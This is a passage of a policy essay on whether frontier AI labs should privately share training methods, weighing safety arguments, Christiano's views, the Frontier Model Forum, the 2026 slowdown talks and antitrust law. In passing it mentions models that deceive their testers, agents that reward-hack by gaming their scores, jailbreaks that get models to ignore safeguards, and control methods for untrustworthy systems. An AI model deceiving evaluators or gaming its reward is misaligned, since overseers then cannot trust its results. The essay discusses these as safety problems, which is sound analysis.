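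If the spillover is large, the extra lead is short and the fix may help little. Suppose the fix lowers the outside lab's risk only to 38 percent. The exchange then does harm if the careful labs' risk rises from 10 percent to more than about 13 percent. Supporters can reply that careful labs would also use the lead to make their own systems safer, so their risk might fall. That is plausible if they pause before reaching the critical level, but not if they only reach it sooner.

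### Safety research needs time at each level

The most general objection to speeding up is that safety researchers need time with each generation of models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this argument against countries racing to build human-level AI, but most of it applies to any arrangement that speeds up the leading labs.

The argument starts from a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a *safety range*, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a *capability frontier*, the highest level it has reached. The developer is safe as long as the range stays above the frontier. Safety research raises the range, and capabilities research raises the frontier. Tests and forecasts help the developer see when the frontier is about to overtake the range, so that it knows when it has to stop or slow down.

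Much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop. A test that reveals a dangerous ability does little good if the company will release the model anyway. Methods for controlling an untrustworthy system work only up to some level of capability, so a developer that relies on them must be able to stay below that level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded that racing weakens the research that is supposed to make a race safe.

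A longer lead makes it easier for the careful labs to stop, which a supporter of private sharing could count in its favour if the spillover is low enough. In the example, a spillover above 0.77 leaves the careful labs with less room to stop than they started with.

The other part of the argument is that faster development leaves less time for safety work. If AI develops twice as fast, each generation of models is the most advanced for only half as long, so researchers can do less safety work at each level of capability and will have done less in total by the time models reach a dangerous one. Suppose a team needs three months to work out why a model deceives its testers. If a new generation arrives every four months, the team has a month left to apply what it has learned. If one arrives every two months, the team is still studying the old model when the lab starts using its replacement.

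*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an interview in which Christiano said the data were consistent with AI progress having roughly doubled in pace over the previous 6 to 12 months. A 1.2x speed-up from private sharing would come on top of that doubling.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also acknowledge the opposing view that safety research depends on having strong systems to study and use. Their own argument holds "all else being equal", and a lab could in principle keep up by doubling its safety staff. But in a race, they expect competition to lead labs to put people and AI systems into capabilities research instead.

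A sharing group that paused for its whole lead could still gain time with near-critical systems, as in the earlier example. But it would have less time at each lower capability level, where researchers could have learned which safety methods keep working as models become more capable.

### Christiano's case for some acceleration

In a 2023 essay, Christiano argued that some acceleration did little harm and that wider knowledge of AI capabilities helped a great deal. He was considering whether ARC Evals (later METR) should publish what it knew about language model agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. He favoured publishing the tests, the results, and discussions of what the agents could and couldn't do. He would also have published small improvements in agent design if they were hard to separate from the results. But he advised strongly against speeding up agents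 as a way to improve safety, and the essay was about public information, not a private exchange of training methods.

His case for tolerating acceleration depended on agents being a neglected field. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models, and if they were spending only millions on agents, many easy improvements remained. Somebody would make those improvements eventually, perhaps all at once and at a more dangerous time. Making them early would leave fewer for later and so slow later progress. He guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day, later progress would be delayed by half a day, and he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable.

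He also guessed that for technical safety work, a day when AI is very powerful is worth about two ordinary days. The half-day given back is then worth $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ ordinary day, which exactly offsets the day lost to acceleration. If agents give back 0.9 days, the gain is nearly twice the loss, and if they give back nothing, the day is lost. He thought those later days were even more valuable for policy, because governments respond to what AI can do.

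Agents bring in much of Anthropic's revenue in 2026, so they are not a neglected field. Christiano reasoned that an advance gives back the least time where investment is already high, so a new agent method shared today would probably give back much less than half a day for each day of acceleration. There may also be little time left in which it could do so. In November 2026, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. If he is roughly right, a month lost now is one of the valuable late months.

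For a sharing group, time given back reduces the benefit as well as the harm. If half of the 4 months in the example were given back, the careful labs would arrive in month 22 instead of month 20. With no spillover, their lead would be 8 months instead of 10.

Christiano also thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because they worked in steps that people could read and would probably have approved of. Better agents would also let developers reach a given level of ability with weaker underlying models, which he thought were less likely to deceive anyone. He thought agents might become as useful as people before developers saw any serious *reward hacking*, in which a system games its score instead of doing the task properly. Of all his premises, this one has held up worst, and his 2026 lectures are largely about reward hacking by agents.

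He also doubted that publishing ideas made much difference, because several people usually found them independently. This is a good argument against worrying too much about publication, but it applies equally to private sharing. Members of the group gain little by keeping an idea to themselves if outside labs would soon find it anyway.

The premise about knowledge of capabilities has held up better. In what he called a wild guess, Christiano put the benefits of sharing this information at 5 to 10 times the harm from the acceleration it caused. Developers who underestimate their systems take too few precautions, and people outside the field learn more from published tests than experts do. Governments have since begun to act on particular models, as with the June export order.

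But public concern grew mainly after an accident. *ModelTalk*, by Schneider, Lambert and Sun, discusses why the Hugging Face hack worried people when years of warnings about extinction had not. Even then, President Trump called the matter a conspiracy when Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Christiano had allowed for an accident having this effect when he wrote in 2023 that information about capabilities would be a main driver of policy unless there were major warning shots.

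The strongest part of his case therefore supports sharing test results, and it supports publishing them, not restricting them to a few labs. It says little in favour of swapping training methods. Christiano now argues that labs should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He fears that China could steal an advanced system while progress was very fast, after which the leading labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. (Christiano recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but gave these views as his own.)

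This isn't a complete reversal. In 2023 he was undecided about agents but already thought that speeding up AI in general was probably harmful.

### Safety techniques that encourage riskier use

Safety research can speed up the field too. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped make ChatGPT possible, and ChatGPT's success drew a lot of money into AI.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns of a related problem. A country that receives the "seatbelts and brakes" for AI may drive faster and more dangerously. More reliable AI is more likely to be used in weapons or essential services, where a safer but still unreliable system could start a crisis or cause a serious accident. Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect in their model of rival states, but RAND's example comes from real decisions about nuclear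 weapons.

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. But American officials later hesitated to share the technology with Pakistan because they feared that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them closer to ready for launch, increasing the overall risk.

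The case shows that officials took the danger seriously, but not that they were right, since nobody knows what Pakistan would have done with the devices.

The same could happen inside a sharing group. A member that receives a good method for detecting deception might test its models more thoroughly, or might decide it can now safely train a much larger model. Training the larger model would use up the safety gain and bring the critical level closer.

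RAND also considers the objection that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American technical secrets eventually. It partly agrees, but replies that even a few months' lead could matter if progress becomes much faster. A sharing group could make the same argument, provided its secrets keep the outside lab a few months behind.

Some kinds of cooperation carry less risk. Bucknall and colleagues thought rival countries could best work together on shared protocols and on ways to verify what others are doing with AI. RAND preferred to avoid technical subjects and exchange experience with risk management and incident reporting. When RAND wrote, all three of China's existing AI regulations required both in some form. Such exchanges might still make a recipient overconfident, but a careless lab that reads about somebody else's accident can learn what to guard against without learning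 how to build a stronger system.

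## What labs exchange today and what competition law allows

Leading AI labs already warn each other about attacks, security flaws and dangerous abilities in their models. They don't pool training methods for the sake of safety, and none of the plans they discussed in 2026 would change that. Competition law is one reason for their caution, although American courts are much more likely to accept joint research by rivals than an agreement to slow down.

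### The Frontier Model Forum and other exchanges

Labs exchange information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that members can share under it. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The second is threats, such as who is trying to steal a model and how. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons.

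Labs can exchange information in the last category without sharing capabilities research. For example, a lab can report that its model has learned to break into company networks without explaining how it trained the model. Other labs then know what to test for. They also learn that the ability is achievable, as Google and DeepMind did from GPT-3, so even this exchange could speed members up a little.

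Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part in the Frontier Model Forum's information exchange. Under the terms in the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), they can use what they learn only for safety and security, such as detecting attacks, testing models or improving safeguards. They can use it to fine-tune a model to close a known safety gap, but not just to make a model more capable. The Forum reported that the first year had led to concrete improvements at member companies but didn't describe any, so outsiders can't judge how much the exchange achieves.

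Labs also cooperate against distillation. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. This cooperation may preserve the three labs' lead, which is one benefit of private sharing, without making any of them faster, which is the main drawback. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to discuss the case but said his team monitored such collaboration.

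In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have feared that access to unreleased models would attract regulators' attention.

Two other arrangements come closer to sharing capability. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a consortium exclusive access to its Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members could use the model without Anthropic having to teach them how to build one. Microsoft, which owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, has rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032. This is probably the nearest thing to a private exchange of capabilities research between two leading developers, but Microsoft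 obtained the rights through a commercial deal, not by showing that it was careful.

### Why labs publish less

As labs publish less, they have more they could share privately. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the training compute and the data. OpenAI cited both competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, a problem Brundage and colleagues had warned about in 2018.

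Labs hold back some safety research too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI, along with stricter internal review. Current and former staff said the aim was to protect the company's competitive position. Some said the company had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation against OpenAI, and had refused to publish results showing that its Gemini models were less capable or less safe than rival models. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

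The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies share less if they expect a regulator to penalise them, a competitor to benefit or somebody to sue. A private exchange of safety findings could overcome some of these fears without giving anyone a better training method.

### The talks of 2026

In 2026 the leading labs began to discuss cooperating much more closely, mostly on standards and the pace of development. By June, Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body with US government backing. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he compared it to FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

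On 12 September, Dario Amodei published his call to slow down. He wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", CBS News reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The waiver would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026).

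Smaller developers were suspicious. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objected the next day to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he was alarmed when companies asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because he thought they wanted barriers to new competitors. This was his personal opinion, but the FTC is one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. President Trump had already dismissed fears about AI as a hoax.

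Also on 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Altman likewise said the labs didn't have to wait for an exemption or new laws before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

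Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But Claims Journal wrote in mid-September that any AI proposal had only a slim chance of passing by the end of the year.

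On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging an illegal agreement to slow development. They sought to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but argue that a joint slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

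The standards body then took a different form from the one Hassabis had proposed. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set it up without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reported that the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but that the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first.

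The new body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors, and it might also test models itself. Its planners didn't expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of assessments, but might include them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to entry. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that the plan's enforcement powers were unclear. All this comes from unnamed people who spoke to one publication, and the details may have changed.

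AI companies still wanted an exemption. By early October they had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one that would permit a coordinated slowdown, and the administration called the request "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In November Olayinka James, who runs an AI assurance company, told a conference in Lagos that a White House Accord had committed frontier labs to outside auditors and board oversight (Nairametrics, 2026, *Global enterprise AI Firm, AURÄI, Launches to Monitor, Govern, and Certify AI*). One remark at a product launch is weak evidence that the accord has much force.

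The labs discussed how to test models, report accidents and perhaps slow down together, but none of these plans includes sharing capabilities research. The plans would reduce the danger from racing without bringing the critical level closer, so the labs' ability to cooperate on them doesn't show that they want to share training methods or could do so safely.

### How US law judges agreements between rivals

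Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans agreements that restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains how this ban might apply to AI labs.

Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement, though companies can agree without signing anything. A lab that decides by itself to pause doesn't violate Section 1, even if it hopes others will follow. The subscribers who sued over the slowdown therefore have to show that the executives who backed Amodei did more than publicly support the same idea.

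Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without considering whether they did any good. These usually include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Exchanging information can be illegal too. If two labs tell each other their planned prices or release dates, they can compete less hard without promising each other anything. Technical information is usually safer, but it may reveal commercial plans. Felstead noted that a lab with access to a rival's unreleased model might be able to infer sensitive market information.

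The Justice Department and the FTC can bring civil cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general, customers and competitors can sue as well, so approval from federal officials doesn't remove the risk of a lawsuit. Private plaintiffs who win can normally collect three times their losses. The subscribers' suit came within a week of Amodei's essay.

### What the research law changes

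Congress passed a law in 1984 to make joint research less risky, and extended it in 1993 as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act requires courts to use the rule of reason for qualifying joint ventures. A venture that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC can limit any damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses, rather than three times that amount. A venture that wins in court may be able to recover its legal fees.

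The Act defines a joint venture broadly, to include experiments, the testing of models and prototypes, and the "collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information". Felstead thought this would probably cover labs that designed safety tests together or exchanged technical benchmarks. It seems to cover an exchange of training methods too, since the definition doesn't depend on whether the research makes a product safer or more powerful.

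The protection may not cover an informal understanding between researchers, because the part of the Act that guarantees the rule of reason applies to people making or performing a contract. The Act also excludes agreements that divide markets or restrict what members sell, and exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the research doesn't reasonably require. When members notify the agencies, the agencies publish their names and the general subject of the research. An outside lab could learn from the notice that its rivals were collaborating, though not which methods they were sharing.

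In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines that set out "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to harm competition. A research collaboration qualified if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They asked for views on a replacement in February 2026, but according to aicentral had not issued one by July. Labs can still ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal before they start.

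### Slowing down and shutting out a rival

The Act gives much less help to labs that agree to pause. A court could treat their agreement not to develop or release products as a limit on output and therefore illegal per se. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, called a coordinated pause perhaps the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. A credible pause needs clear promises, checks and penalties for cheating, but these would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

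Even under the rule of reason, safety might not work as a defence for the labs. An engineering association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition leads to better results. Felstead thought a court might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by outside tests, since an AI catastrophe could harm people who never bought the product. But a lab's lawyers would be taking a large risk if they relied on this.

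Lawyers for a sharing group would have an easier case if they argued that sharing leads to better products. The old guidelines recognised that collaboration could bring products to market faster, and the European Union gives a similar reason for favouring joint research. So the group's best legal defence would be that sharing speeds up AI, which is also the main safety argument against sharing.

To arrange a pause with less legal risk, labs could each contract separately with the same outside auditor, who would tell all of them to stop if one lab's model failed a test. Felstead considered this easier to defend than a direct agreement, though one lab's failure would still hold back another lab's products. If a law required the pause, labs would not break antitrust law by obeying it.

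OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it raises the same problem. OpenAI could stop competing without an agreement. But the rival would presumably have to accept its help, and Felstead warned that a court might then see an agreement to restrict output. A deal in which a laggard ends some research in return for a leading lab's older discoveries would be riskier still, because the laggard would be accepting a benefit for promising not to compete.

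Labs that jointly refuse to share with a competitor may also harm competition, though a single lab is usually free to keep its methods to itself. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news-sharing cooperative, over rules that stopped members from selling news to non-members and let members make it hard for their own competitors to join. The case is a closer parallel to labs sharing research than most, because the newspapers also produced and pooled information.

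Exclusion isn't always illegal, however. In a 1985 case about a buying cooperative for office suppliers, the Supreme Court said courts should not automatically condemn the expulsion of a member. A plaintiff would first have to show that the cooperative had market power, or exclusive access to something a business needed to compete. aicentral cites an analysis arguing that Project Glasswing's exclusive access to Mythos Preview could violate Section 1.

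| What the labs agree to do | How a US court would probably judge it | Whether the research Act helps |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange training methods | Rule of reason | Yes, if they have a contract and keep to research |
| Pause development together | Possibly illegal per se | Probably not |
| Keep a rival out of the exchange | Usually rule of reason, with more risk if the rival needs the methods to compete | Unclear |

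### Whether labs need a waiver

Amodei asked for a waiver and OpenAI said none was necessary. Both may have been right, because OpenAI's Lehane was talking about cooperation on safety, while Amodei wanted to discuss the pace of development. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow labs to coordinate on safety and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate work on safety and security needed no exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

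The labs had a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and in 2015 Congress added an explicit exemption. Warnings about jailbreaks or stolen models are very similar to this kind of information. Mondaq pointed out that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle whether labs can coordinate on pace, capabilities or release dates. It also warned that private plaintiffs might sue over safety measures that regulators accept.

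An exemption for safety information might cover some capabilities research by accident. In 2025 the Law Reform Institute drafted a bill to exempt exchanges of information "relating to a frontier model risk" if the purpose was to prevent, investigate or reduce that risk. A method that only made training cheaper would not qualify, but labs might honestly say that a method for making models generalise more reliably reduces risk. If Congress wanted to exempt only safety work, it would have to decide how to treat methods that improve both safety and capabilities.

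### Research agreements in Europe

The European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts many research agreements in advance. Under a 2023 regulation, competitors can generally qualify if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25 percent. All of them must normally have access to the final results. They lose the exemption if they fix prices or, with some exceptions, limit output.

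A group of leading labs would probably hold more than 25 percent of the market. Its exchange could still be legal, but the members would have to show that the benefits justified any harm to competition and that consumers received a fair share of them. They would need to satisfy European rules as well as American ones if the exchange affected competition in Europe.

### Three labs share and exclude a fourth

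Suppose three leading American labs, A, B and C, sign a contract to exchange training methods. They refuse to admit lab D, which is nine months behind. The contract excludes prices, customers and release dates from the exchange, and each lab still decides for itself what to build and sell.

A US court would probably judge the exchange itself under the rule of reason. A, B and C could argue that the exchange would help them avoid duplicated work and offer better models sooner. A plaintiff could reply that the three would pursue fewer independent ideas and sell more similar products. The plaintiff could also cite d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, in which firms that share everything but keep separate budgets may do less research.

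Much would depend on how many other labs could compete. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Ferguson called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious" but declined to say whether four or five major labs were enough. The research Act lets courts consider capacity worldwide where appropriate, so A, B and C could cite Chinese labs as competitors, as well as D. Under the old guidelines, they would have needed at least three close substitutes for their joint research.

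If the exchange worked as its supporters hope, those substitutes would fall further behind. The group would still face plenty of competition with a six-week lead, but it might face none if the lead grew to three years. A shorter lead would therefore make the group easier to defend in court, but it would also leave less time to spend on safety.

D's best argument would be that it couldn't compete without the shared methods. A, B and C would have a stronger case if they had published their entry requirements in advance, applied them to themselves and let an independent evaluator decide whether D met them. They would also do better to exclude D for weak security than for reckless plans. A lab that leaks would destroy the value of everyone's research, which is an ordinary business reason to keep it out. If they said D was too dangerous to be allowed to compete, they would be making much the same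 argument as the engineers made in 1978.

The contract should also let each member share its own methods with D. If A, B and C all promised never to do so, their agreement would look more like the Associated Press rules. But without some restriction, A could pass B's methods to D, and the exchange would soon collapse. A reasonable compromise would be to let each member decide who gets its own discoveries but require it to keep the others' confidential.

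The group would face the greatest legal danger when it tried to use its lead. If A, B and C agreed to pause for six months before reaching the critical level, they would probably lose the research Act's protection for that promise. They could argue that the pause was a necessary part of the exchange, because no lab would share its best methods unless the others promised to use them carefully. The old guidelines allowed the rule of reason for restrictions reasonably necessary to a useful collaboration, but a court might still decide that the labs had simply agreed to limit output.

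A could pause alone, but B and C would still have its methods and no duty to wait. The three could ask Congress to require a pause, or sign separate contracts with an auditor, but they would need to arrange this before sharing anything valuable. A lawsuit over the pause could take years, while the lead might last only a few months, so lawyers might advise A, B and C not to pause even if the labs expected to win.
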